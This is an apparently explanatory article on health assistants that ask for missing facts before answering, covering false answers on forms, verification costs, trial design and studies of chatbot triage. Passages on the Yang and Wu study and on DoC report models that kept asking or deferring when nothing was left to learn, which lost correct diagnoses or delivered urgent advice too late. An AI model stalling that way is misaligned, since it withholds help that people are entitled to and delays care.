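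Online forms for contacting a GP can also lead people to give false answers. In *Econsult*, a post on Care Opinion, a website where patients describe their experiences of British health services, a patient with a serious problem wrote that a form had sent them back to reception, which wouldn't book an appointment without the form. "In the end I lied about my symptoms," the patient wrote. In another Care Opinion post, a patient said the form had told them to speak to someone that day, and the surgery had advised them to "tweak" their answers. The surgery apologised for the word and suggested that patients be "mindful" instead.

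Nobody has checked these individual complaints, but they describe a serious design fault. If a warning blocks the form and the alternative it recommends doesn't exist, the person can continue only by changing the answer that triggered the warning. The doctor who later reads the form may never learn about the most important symptom. It would be safer to let the person acknowledge the warning and continue, with the true answer kept on record for staff.

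People can give false answers without meaning to deceive. *eConsult is broken*, a patient's post on Care Opinion, describes being unable to get past some screens without choosing a symptom unrelated to their illness. Another patient on Care Opinion wanted general advice and had no symptoms, but the form required some. The surgery replied that it couldn't edit a national system that has to catch dangerous symptoms. An option such as "none of these" would let people answer truthfully without removing the safety questions.

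An AI assistant that only gives advice doesn't ration appointments, so its users have less reason to exaggerate their symptoms. That changes if it can book a doctor or move someone up a queue.

### Careless answers and honest mistakes

Many people give false replies just to move on to the next question, rather than to get a particular result. Survey researchers call giving an answer that is merely good enough to move on "satisficing". It is common when people see no point in the question.

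*Meaningless Use* (Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues, 2023) examined a field for the patient's employment that emergency department staff in New York had to fill in before they could admit a patient. The information was for the state's benefit, not for the patient's care. As with the prescribing alert in Philadelphia, clinicians could not proceed without responding, but this field accepted any response. Clinicians had filled it in for all 100 randomly selected patients, entering "N/A" for 92 and "retired" for eight, but only seven entries matched the hospital's registration records, and one doctor had made all seven.

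When asked why they didn't enter the information, nearly all staff said it was irrelevant to the visit. The time of day, a rough guide to how busy the department was, made no significant difference. Registration clerks had already asked every patient about their job, so the hospital could have copied the answer across.

Requiring an answer sometimes helps. *Data missingness in the Michigan NEMSIS (MI-EMSIS) dataset*, a study of ambulance records, found that required details such as age, gender and race were missing or invalid about 18% of the time, compared with 53% for allergies and 68% for current medication. Crews may find age easier to establish than medication, so the requirement probably explains only part of the gap. People interviewed for the study said crews often entered the "bare minimum" needed to submit a report.

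Time and autonomy also matter. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a physician says it takes two hours to enter one patient's information properly but ten minutes to write it down. Another resented being told what to enter. Users of an AI assistant may feel the same about a long list of questions, and no employer requires them to answer.

Some false answers are honest mistakes. A parent may read "24" from a scale set to pounds and type it as the child's weight. The child weighs about 11 kg, but an assistant that assumes kilograms will recommend more than twice the right dose. Other people don't know their weight or rely on an old measurement.

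It can be hard to tell whether a wrong answer is a mistake or deliberate. Gallup, the polling company, calculates obesity rates from the height and weight people report, and suggests that vanity may explain why its estimates are typically lower than those from clinical measurements. A customer who wants a weight-loss medicine has an incentive to overstate their weight instead. The direction of the error depends on why people are being asked, so an operator can't correct self-reported weights by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

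One reply can have several causes. The man who put 10 for nearly everything also told Dorata and colleagues that he couldn't express his feelings as a number. An open question might have helped with that, whereas a stricter check on his honesty wouldn't have.

| Why the reply is false | Example | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants a result that the truth would deny them | A customer overstates their weight to get a medicine | Remove the reward for lying, or verify the fact |
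| The person wants to get the question over with | A clinician enters "N/A" to admit a patient | Drop the question, fill it in from existing records or explain why it matters |
| The person doesn't know or misreads the fact | A parent gives pounds instead of kilograms | Ask for the unit, repeat the value back or suggest a measurement |

The wrong remedy can make matters worse. If software stops accepting "N/A", someone who doesn't care about the question may enter a plausible value instead, and nobody will be able to tell it is false. That is another reason for an assistant to accept "I don't know" as a reply.

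Intent is also hard to infer from a log. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that patients have described vomiting in pregnancy and rectal bleeding in boxes meant for administrative requests. Some may have wanted to avoid the medical questions, but others may not have known which box to use. An assistant should respond to an urgent symptom wherever a user mentions it.

### What each remedy costs

A designer can make lying harder by not revealing which reply leads to an answer. One complaint to the GPhC concerned a questionnaire that made inaccurate answers easier by listing the medicines that would rule a customer out. Asking customers which medicines they take would have revealed less. But if the criteria are hidden, honest people may disclose their medical history before learning that they never qualified. A reasonable compromise is to say at the start who the service is for, without marking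 the disqualifying reply beside each question.

This advice applies only to questions about eligibility. When the assistant needs a fact only to give a correct answer, it should still explain why it is asking.

Consistency checks take little effort and work well against mistakes. If a parent says that a two-year-old weighs 24 kg, the assistant can ask whether the scale was set to pounds. The GPhC tells pharmacies to use automated systems that flag suspicious orders, such as those that seem to come from different people but share payment details. These checks can't detect a consistent false story, and they sometimes flag honest people. A parent who first says 8 kg and then 11 kg may have just weighed the child. The assistant should ask which figure is right, not treat the change as evidence of lying. Checking across separate conversations would catch more, but the operator would have to keep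 records of what people said about their health.

Asking for a measurement or a document is a stronger check, but much more intrusive. Complaints to the GPhC show that some pharmacies demanded photographs of customers in tight clothes or underwear and blamed the regulator, whose rules don't require them. Others told wheelchair users that a weight from a hoist scale was insufficient evidence. GP practices complained that online prescribers were asking them to confirm that a medicine was suitable, which added to their workload and shifted a clinical decision onto them. GPs also worry about confidentiality, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPs raise confidentiality and safety concerns about online prescribing of weight-loss drugs*.

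Verification can also drive people to worse sources. *Almost half of weight-loss drug users modify doses, finds survey*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, describes a survey of 2,000 people, 501 of whom had used weight-loss drugs. It reports that 28% of respondents said they had knowingly bought the injections from unlicensed sellers. The survey doesn't establish why, and price may matter more than the checks, since 47% said they had changed their doses to save money. A designer should still count people going to a worse source as a harm of verification, just like people leaving and guessing a dose.

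Checking the buyer also doesn't guarantee who uses the product, and information is even easier to pass on than medication. In a June 2026 survey of people who had taken or were considering weight-loss treatment, about one in five said they would share their injections with family or friends, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Around one in five adults would share weight-loss jabs with friends*.

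For an ordinary question about a dose, a photograph of the label could help the assistant catch a misreading while revealing little private information. The photograph should be optional, because some parents will find it easier to type the numbers. An assistant is much less suited to checking a professional licence or a passport. It would have to judge whether the image is genuine, and its operator would hold a record linking a named person to their question. Someone asking about HIV treatment or an abortion could have good reason to fear that record.

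Another approach is to give an answer that remains safe if the user's reply is false. Before building any check, the designer can assume that the user has lied and work out what harm the answer would do. If the harm is small, the assistant can accept the reply and state the fact it relied on. If the harm is serious, the assistant can give everyone the safe information, such as the warning signs of too much sedation, and withhold the dosing. The assistant doesn't have to request documents or accuse anyone, but a real clinician gets a less useful answer.

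The last option is to leave eligibility to someone who can verify it. A hospital can put its assistant behind the staff login, so the assistant never has to ask whether a user is a clinician. A public assistant can explain the criteria for a weight-loss medicine, help the person prepare for the appointment and leave the decision to a prescriber. The GPhC's *Providing weight management services FAQs* similarly advises pharmacies to direct people elsewhere if the pharmacy can't verify what it needs to know. This approach disadvantages people who have a good reason to ask but no credentials, such as a daughter who manages her father's medicines at home.

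All these checks take time from honest people and may suggest that the operator distrusts them. Even questions that aren't about honesty can cause resentment. Patients quoted in *What helps patients access web-based services in primary care* called emergency screening questions, including one about whether they were breathing, "stupid" and "irrelevant". The assistant should therefore rarely ask about eligibility, and when it does, it should not hint that the person is probably lying.

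### Does a stated profession or purpose tell an assistant anything?

The simplest check is to ask people what they do or why they want to know. Asking can help because even unverified answers can carry information. *Do callers to out-of-hours care misuse an option to jump the phone queue?* (Ebert, Huibers and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for this from a trial with two medical phone services in Denmark. Callers with an even date of birth heard that they could press 9 to go to the front of the queue if their condition was severe enough. Nobody checked before moving them up.

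Only about 3% of callers pressed the button to jump the queue. Staff judged that 18.5% of the adults who pressed it had a severe and potentially life-threatening problem, compared with 4.8% of the adults who had the option but waited. At one of the services, 12.3% of those who pressed it got an ambulance, compared with 2.1% of those who didn't. Staff didn't know during the call who had pressed the button, so this couldn't have influenced the decision to send an ambulance.

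Staff rated 23% of the queue jumps as not relevant, taking the caller's whole situation into account. On medical grounds alone, they rated 35% of the jumps for adults and 45% of those for children as not relevant. These callers weren't necessarily lying, since a frightened parent can honestly overestimate how ill a child is. Staff could infer less when a caller didn't press the button. If 3% of adults pressed it, roughly nine in ten of those with a potentially life-threatening problem stayed in the queue. Likewise, a user who doesn't mention being a nurse may still be one.

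The case against relying on claims is that the Danish callers typically had only a few minutes to gain and would soon be talking to a professional, whereas an assistant that releases restricted information to anyone who claims a profession offers a larger reward, and nobody follows up on the claim. At the service that recorded expected waits, callers who jumped the queue had a median expected wait of six minutes and actually waited a median of 46 seconds. Callers who had the option but didn't use it had a median expected wait of two minutes, which suggests that people used the button more when it would save them more time.

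Whether an assistant should act on what people say about themselves depends partly on how many of them lie. Suppose 100 people ask for the dosing of a strong sedative, and 20 of them are clinicians who say so. If eight of the other 80 falsely claim to be clinicians, 20 of the 28 claims are true. Giving the dosing to everyone who makes the claim is then worthwhile if the harm of answering a liar is less than 2.5 times the benefit of answering a clinician (20 ÷ 8). If 40 people lie, the limit falls to 0.5. Even with only eight liars, the assistant would give them the dosing and refuse 72 people who told the truth. An operator rarely knows how many people lie, and the number will probably rise once people learn which claim works.

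A stated purpose is weaker evidence than a stated profession, because an official register can confirm that someone is a nurse but not why they are asking. Those who favour asking reply that most people are honest, and that someone who lies to get information is partly responsible for how they use it. This is a fair point about blame, but the information could still harm other people.

Both kinds of question are useful when they only help the assistant fit its answer to the person, and in such cases it can take people at their word. A landlord and a tenant need different advice on ending a tenancy, and neither normally gains by posing as the other. A clinician may want a drug's interactions in technical terms, while a patient wants to know what to avoid.

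When a user's claim would lead the assistant to give dangerous information, the designer should consider how much harm the answer would add. If the dosing is already in a public leaflet, asking for the user's profession does little to prevent harm and inconveniences everyone. An unverified claim shouldn't be enough to release information that is hard to find and could seriously hurt someone.

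## Measuring whether asking first improves outcomes

An assistant that asks first can collect the right facts from truthful people and still not improve outcomes. Some of those people would have found the right answer anyway, and the people who leave when asked may lose more than the others gain. To find out whether asking first helps, an operator has to compare people who were asked with similar people who weren't. The most reliable way is a randomised trial, which assigns people to the two groups by chance.

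The trial needs three groups. In one, the assistant answers immediately based on its best guess. In another, it gives a branching answer that covers each possible case. In the third, it asks for the missing facts before it answers. Without the branching group, researchers could attribute an improvement to asking first when a two-line table of the possible cases would also have produced it.

### An outcome outside the conversation

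Before the trial starts, the researchers should choose an outcome in the user's life or task, such as the volume of medicine a parent measures out. They should not use a rating of the reply, because people often fail to notice a wrong answer. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions were more satisfied but accepted more mistakes, and a faulty answer scored only 0.35 points lower for usefulness on a seven-point scale. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified an answer that broke a stated requirement, and only one identified an answer that contradicted its source.

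Expert ratings can mislead too, because they can rise without a measurable improvement in patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Some clinicians had a language model that commented on their records as they worked, and others didn't. Experts rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the arm with the model and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not significant in the adjusted analysis. Patients were equally satisfied in both arms.

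Outcomes also have to be measured over a long enough period. *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) compared triage with usual care at 42 British practices. Patients who rang for a same-day appointment either got one in the usual way or first had a call from a doctor or nurse. Over the next 28 days, patients averaged 1.91 contacts with health services under usual care, 2.65 after triage by a doctor and 2.81 after triage by a nurse. After adjustment, contacts were 33% higher with doctor triage and 48% higher with nurse triage, and counting only the first day would have missed much of this increase. Costs were about the same in all three groups.

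Scoring only the assistant's first answer is a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* notes that earlier work on clarification generally assumes the conversation ends after that answer. When its simulated users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking first often brought no benefit. People who get an immediate answer should therefore be able to continue the conversation, and researchers should measure their final outcomes.

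A trial can test whether asking first improves paracetamol dosing without putting a child at risk. Each participant is assigned an invented child and given a labelled bottle of coloured water and an oral syringe. The outcome is whether the participant draws up the right volume. Real overdoses are too rare to be a good outcome measure. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

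An operator also shouldn't give real parents an answer based on an unstated guess just to make a comparison. If a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone, a trial with real requests should drop the immediate-answer arm and compare the gate only with a branching answer that people can use safely.

### Keeping the arms comparable

A trial should randomise people rather than individual messages. If messages were randomised, someone asked for a child's weight on Monday might include it unprompted on Tuesday, which would improve the answer even if Tuesday's message was in the immediate-answer arm. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians instead of patients for a similar reason, but a configuration error still gave some of the comparison group temporary access to the model.

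All three arms should use the same model and the same dosing table. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with a much less engaging control, such as minimal educational material, which can bias the result. The operator should also leave the assistant unchanged until the trial ends. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with patients about to see a specialist, froze its chatbot before enrolling anyone.

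A trial of a gate has to include people who are likely to struggle with the questions. Campbell and colleagues told receptionists to exclude patients who couldn't speak English or had difficulty communicating by phone. That may have been sensible for telephone triage, but a similar rule here would make the gate's completion rate look too high.

### Why everyone randomised must count

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to an immediate answer and 1,000 to a gate. All the numbers here are invented.

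| | Immediate answer | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replied and chose rightly | Not applicable | 560 of 700 (80%) |
| Left and chose rightly | Not applicable | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Everyone who chose rightly | 620 (62%) | 680 (68%) |

An operator that counts only the people who replied will compare 80% with 62% and report a gain of 18 points. The gain over the whole arm is 6 points, because that figure includes the 300 people who were asked a question, didn't reply, and got nothing from being asked.

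The people who replied also differ from those who left. They may be more careful, or have the bottle within reach. Roughly 700 people in the immediate-answer arm would have replied if asked first, but nobody can identify them because the assistant never asked. If 70% of them chose correctly, asking first raised success by 10 points among people who would reply and lowered it by about 3 points among those who would leave.

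The gain depends heavily on the completion rate, c:

share who choose rightly = 0.8c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.4c

At 70% completion the share is 68%, and at 55% it is 62%, the same as for an immediate answer. Symptomate's chat had a completion rate of 54%, at which this gate would do slightly worse than answering immediately. The formula assumes that success in each group stays the same as completion falls. This may not hold if the additional people who leave differ from those who had already left.

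Trial statisticians call the whole-arm comparison an intention-to-treat analysis. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, defines it as an analysis that includes all randomised participants and keeps each in their assigned arm. The companion guide for planning trials, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, warns that leaving out people who didn't follow the protocol can introduce bias, especially if the rates or reasons differ between arms. A gate almost guarantees such a difference, because only people in one arm can be asked a question and abandon it.

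Leaving patients out of a trial's analysis can bias its results. *Individual Participant Data (IPD) Meta-analyses of Randomised Controlled Trials* describes a check of 133 cancer trials, 69% of which had excluded some randomised patients from their original analyses. Researchers recovered data for about 1,800 of these patients. Without them, the combined results would have favoured the new treatments, though usually slightly. In one analysis of soft tissue sarcoma, chemotherapy's estimated reduction in the death rate fell from 15% to 10% when researchers included the missing patients.

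Before assigning participants to an arm, the researchers should get permission to contact them later, because counting everyone requires finding out what happened to those who left. Some will still not respond. Suppose the researchers reach only 150 of the 300 who left, and 60 of those 150 chose correctly. The gate's total is then 620 if the other 150 all chose wrongly, which is no better than an immediate answer, and 770 if they all chose correctly. The researchers should report this range as well as their best estimate.

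A separate analysis of people who replied to the assistant's question is still useful, as long as nobody presents it as the effect of asking first. It can help a designer tell whether the problem is the assistant's answers or the number of people who leave.

Some requests in a trial may turn out to have contained every essential fact. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* gives reasons for and against excluding participants found ineligible after randomisation. For a gate, it is simplest to keep these requests, because a released gate will also meet complete requests. If the trial is only about incomplete requests, someone who doesn't know which arm a request was in should decide whether to exclude it, based only on the first message.

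### Testing whether the question itself helped

Even a well-run three-arm trial can't show whether the assistant's question was a good one or any extra fact would have helped as much. Yang and Wu used two controls that help separate these explanations in an October 2026 study where medical models could decide, ask or defer.

Researchers took 50 synthetic patient cases and presented each one with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its evidence revealed, which gave 200 matched clinical states. Versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT received identical evidence, and the researchers didn't tell them how much was hidden. A model that asked could choose one question from the remaining items, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to diagnose or defer. All three models chose the same first action in only 63 of the 200 states.

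For the first control, Yang and Wu took the 105 states in which Qwen asked a question that had an answer and reran each with a question picked at random from the same list.

| After one answer | Qwen's chosen question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| Deferred to a clinician | 32.4% | 42.9% |

The difference in correct diagnoses between Qwen's own questions and randomly drawn ones was not significant. Qwen's own questions seem mainly to have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, since wrong diagnoses rose along with correct ones. In 24 of the pairs, the random draw picked the same question as Qwen, but excluding those pairs did not make the difference significant. Comparing Qwen's questions with no question at all would not have shown how little its choice of question added.

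A trial with people could use this control, provided the task is imaginary. In an extra arm, the assistant would ask about the medicine's flavour and then give its best guess at the dose. If people in that arm trusted the answer more than people who got the same guess without being asked anything, the question would have raised their confidence without giving the assistant any useful information.

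In the second control, Qwen received the same 200 states but could only diagnose or abstain. Adding the options to ask and defer cut correct diagnoses from 52.5% of states to 39%, while wrong diagnoses barely changed, at 16% and 15%.

Part of the loss came from asking when there was nothing left to learn. With all the evidence available, Qwen still asked in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Yang and Wu recorded these cases as unresolved. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it abstained in six of the 50 full-evidence cases, got nine wrong and got 35 right. At least ten of the 25 unresolved cases were therefore ones it had diagnosed correctly when it couldn't ask. A program that signals when no facts remain and lets the model answer might recover some of those correct diagnoses.

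The unresolved cases also make the count of wrong diagnoses misleadingly low. With full evidence, Qwen's wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, largely because it often gave no diagnosis. When evidence was missing, they rose from 23 to 28 out of 150. That increase may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that asking made Qwen safer.

The cases were synthetic, with a single round of questions, and both controls used only Qwen. Yang and Wu also had no expert judgement of when a model should defer, and some of the lost diagnoses may be cases that a clinician ought to have seen. The study therefore measures what the options changed but can't establish whether each choice was right.

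### Measures to report together

A single figure is easy to improve at the expense of another. An assistant can raise its completion rate by asking only people who are likely to reply, or obtain more facts by asking everyone for everything. The main outcome therefore needs these measures beside it:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Asking on incomplete requests | Share of requests lacking an essential fact where the assistant asks for it before answering |
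| Asking on complete requests | Share of requests with every essential fact where the assistant asks anyway |
| Facts obtained | Share of conversations that end with enough facts to settle the answer (final sufficiency) |
| Completion | People who supply the facts and get an answer, divided by everyone who saw the question |
| Time | Minutes from the first message to a usable answer, including time spent finding the fact |
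| Harm from delay | People who needed urgent advice and got it late or not at all, or who acted before it came |
| Results by user group | The outcome and all the measures above for each group chosen in advance |

The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor measure of the facts it obtains. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, success levelled off as models asked more questions, while the share of questions that the user could answer fell. Evaluations should also report time and effort separately, because they can move in opposite directions, as they did in the image test in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*.

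An answer can be correct and still come too late. *DoC* (2026) describes a system that listens to a medical conversation and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. In one example, the system was still deferring after more than 90 utterances. It later reached the right diagnosis, but the clinician rated the output only neutral because it came "too late". Such cases can disappear in average waiting times, so a reviewer should read every conversation that contained a red flag and note when the urgent advice appeared.

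Serious harms are usually too rare to compare by count, so each case needs review. Eight patients in the triage trial died within seven days: five in the doctor-triage arm, two in the nurse-triage arm and one in usual care. An independent committee reviewed the deaths, and Campbell and colleagues concluded that the deaths were not associated with the trial. The researchers had not designed the trial to detect differences in safety, so the counts alone could not show whether triage contributed to the deaths.

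Breaking results down by group can reveal a loss that the average hides. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks with an AI customer-service agent. Among Americans, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 percentage points. The agent had to get facts from people through conversation, although it wasn't a gate. A gate that misreads one group's replies would fail that group in the same way.

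When researchers test an assistant that asks for missing facts before it answers, they should report results separately for groups that might find the questions hard, such as people with limited literacy or those using a second language. Small groups give uncertain results, so researchers should recruit enough people in each group they plan to report on.

### Where simulated users help

An operator can cheaply test an assistant in thousands of conversations by having a language model play the user. These tests can show whether the assistant asks for the child's weight, copies "11 kg" correctly, and stops when the label is unreadable. The operator can rerun the same conversations after each change to the assistant.

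A simulated user needs a fixed set of facts, or it may invent a different weight for the child each time. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for software development, gives each simulated user a detailed document that people have checked. It adds personas drawn from real interactions, because users differ in how they express and disclose what they need. Two people who didn't know which persona was in use then judged whether the behaviour matched. A gate's designer could similarly simulate one parent who answers vaguely and another who gives a different weight halfway through.

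By default, simulated users make the assistant's job too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with the models. GPT-4o, playing a customer, wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people, and simulated customers tended to volunteer details that real ones left out. If a simulated parent gives the child's weight and the medicine's strength in the first message, the test can't show whether the assistant would have asked for them.

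Results also depend on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. Simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with Americans about 31% of the time, but on tasks with 60% success in simulation, it succeeded with Americans 39% of the time.

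Completion is the hardest measure to get from simulated users. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with the real one. Among customers who eventually didn't buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulated customers kept considering the offer when the real ones were losing interest.

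Telling the model that it could lose interest made the average more realistic, but much of the added reluctance appeared in simulations of customers who had actually bought. Similarly, if a designer programmed 30% of simulated parents to leave, the result would only reflect that assumption. Chen's percentages don't apply to parents, because refusing to buy a service is different from abandoning a question about a dose, but there is still little reason to expect a model to predict which parents would give up.

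Randomly assigning simulated users to two assistants doesn't make the comparison fair. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model playing a person uses the conversation to fill in whatever the person's description leaves out. A simulated 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete if the fitness assistant talks technically, and someone less active if it doesn't. The two groups then contain different people, even though they started with the same descriptions.

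Lin and colleagues check for this by asking about a trait that the assistant can't have changed, then measuring how far the answers differ between arms:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in one arm − share in the other|

If 70% of simulated parents in the gate arm say they own scales, but only 50% in the other arm do, the distance is 0.2. Some difference will arise by chance, but a large one suggests that the gate has made the simulated parents better equipped as well as improving the answers. Stating relevant traits in each parent's description, such as whether they own scales, reduces this problem. Adding details unrelated to the test helps less consistently and can make the problem worse.

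*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the trouble that real people had, which is another reason for caution about simulation. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold.

### A cheaper evaluation in stages

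Few operators can begin with thousands of participants. They can spend less by dividing the work into four stages and going on only if the gate passes each one:

1. **Log review.** Reviewers read a few hundred past requests and mark which essential facts are missing. They also estimate how often the assistant's guess was right, where the log contains enough to tell. If facts are rarely missing or the guess is nearly always right, the operator can stop here.
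2. **Simulation.** The assistant faces matched requests with and without each essential fact, including some that the designer makes by removing details from complete ones. Simulated users give clear, vague and contradictory replies. The designer fixes missed facts, needless questions and misread answers before involving anyone else.
3. **Small trial.** Real people get an immediate answer, a branching answer or the gate, usually for an imaginary task. The main purpose is to measure completion and find questions that people misunderstand.
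4. **Monitored release.** The gate goes to a random share of real users, while the others keep the existing reply, provided it is safe. The operator follows outcomes in both groups and expands the release only if the gate does better.

The third stage can be small because completion is easier to estimate than a modest gain in outcomes. With 200 people in the gate arm and 70% completion, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is small enough to tell 70% from the invented trial's break-even rate of 55%. The margin for the difference in outcomes between two arms of 200 would be about 9 points, so the trial could easily miss a real gain of 6 points. Detecting that gain four times out of five takes about 1,000 people per arm, which is more practical during the release.

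Paid participants may answer questions that would make other people quit, so the operator must measure completion again in the fourth stage. It should also set stopping rules before the release, before anyone has a result to defend. In the invented example, it might pause the gate if completion fell clearly below 55%, or if even one person with a red flag had to answer a question before getting urgent advice.

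After the release, the operator should keep giving a small random group of users the best safe alternative to asking first, such as an answer that covers each likely case. A new model may infer missing facts more accurately than the old one, or write worse questions, and without a comparison group the operator couldn't tell whether asking first was still worthwhile.

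## What happens when health chatbots ask, or fail to ask

Between August and October 2024, researchers in Oxford asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were ill and decide what to do. Their trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used ten invented scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

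Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| | Models with the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

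People using a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

### Where the Oxford answers got lost

Part of the loss happened because the models weren't given all the facts. They mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario. A larger part happened afterwards, when people didn't use what they had read. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

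Asking for missing symptoms could have made up only some of this shortfall. Even when given every fact, the models chose the right level of care 56% of the time. Perfect questioning would therefore probably have raised people's scores by about 12 points, and only if everyone had followed the advice.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted, while the other nine never did. The researchers didn't count how often the models asked, so the trial can't show how often a question would have brought out the missing fact.

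Giving the model more detail didn't always help. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the person told it more. Another participant seems to have held information back on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it later.

The participants were reading about symptoms they didn't have, and each scenario contained irrelevant details to make them choose what to mention. But *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that real users may also leave out context without meaning to, and that this can lead to misleading replies.

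### A test that ruled out questions

The Oxford models could ask questions, but the instructions in a study of ChatGPT Health forbade the model from asking any. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the study in February 2026, a month after OpenAI launched the product. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes their method. They wrote 60 scenarios in 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then presented every scenario in 16 versions, producing 960 replies. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as having no insurance.

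ChatGPT Health handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but it recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of the cases that the physicians considered emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

The study also found a failure that no clarifying question would fix, because the user had already supplied the essential fact. ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. But the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than in those where the user described how they intended to harm themselves.

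In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object to how Ramaswamy and colleagues questioned the model. The prompt required the model to rely only on the message and answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a clarifying question. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard their detailed scenarios as a conservative test because real patients would leave more out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients also describe things wrongly, but that a chatbot can ask them follow-up questions.

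The headline figure of 51.6% also comes from just four of the 60 scenarios, those in which emergency care was the only accepted answer. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each scenario had 16 versions, which produced 64 replies in total. Of these, 33 advised less urgent care, including 28 about asthma.

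Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of all 60 scenarios on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not on ChatGPT Health itself. They changed only the wording and the form of the answer:

| Wording | Form of answer | Right level of care, all 60 scenarios | Under-triaged, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, under the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
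| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

With the patient's wording, the same six models under-triaged 50% of emergencies in free text and 21% when they had to pick a letter. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the free-text replies, and they classed every free-text failure as a C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scorers often gave this reply a C because they had to choose a letter based on its main recommendation and not its contingencies.

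The answer format can also shift the result in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment with a differently written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first took such results as a sign that natural conversation corrects a model's triage errors, but they withdrew that general claim after running the original scenarios.

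None of this shows that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies reliably. It under-triaged one of the four emergencies in their basic versions, so most of its failures came from the other versions, which the six-model comparison left out. A smaller check suggests that those versions matter. It tested two models on an asthma case and a ketoacidosis case, with all 16 versions of each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions. Claude was particularly inconsistent when the text included a biasing remark, such as someone playing down the symptoms.

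### Is "go if it gets worse" enough?

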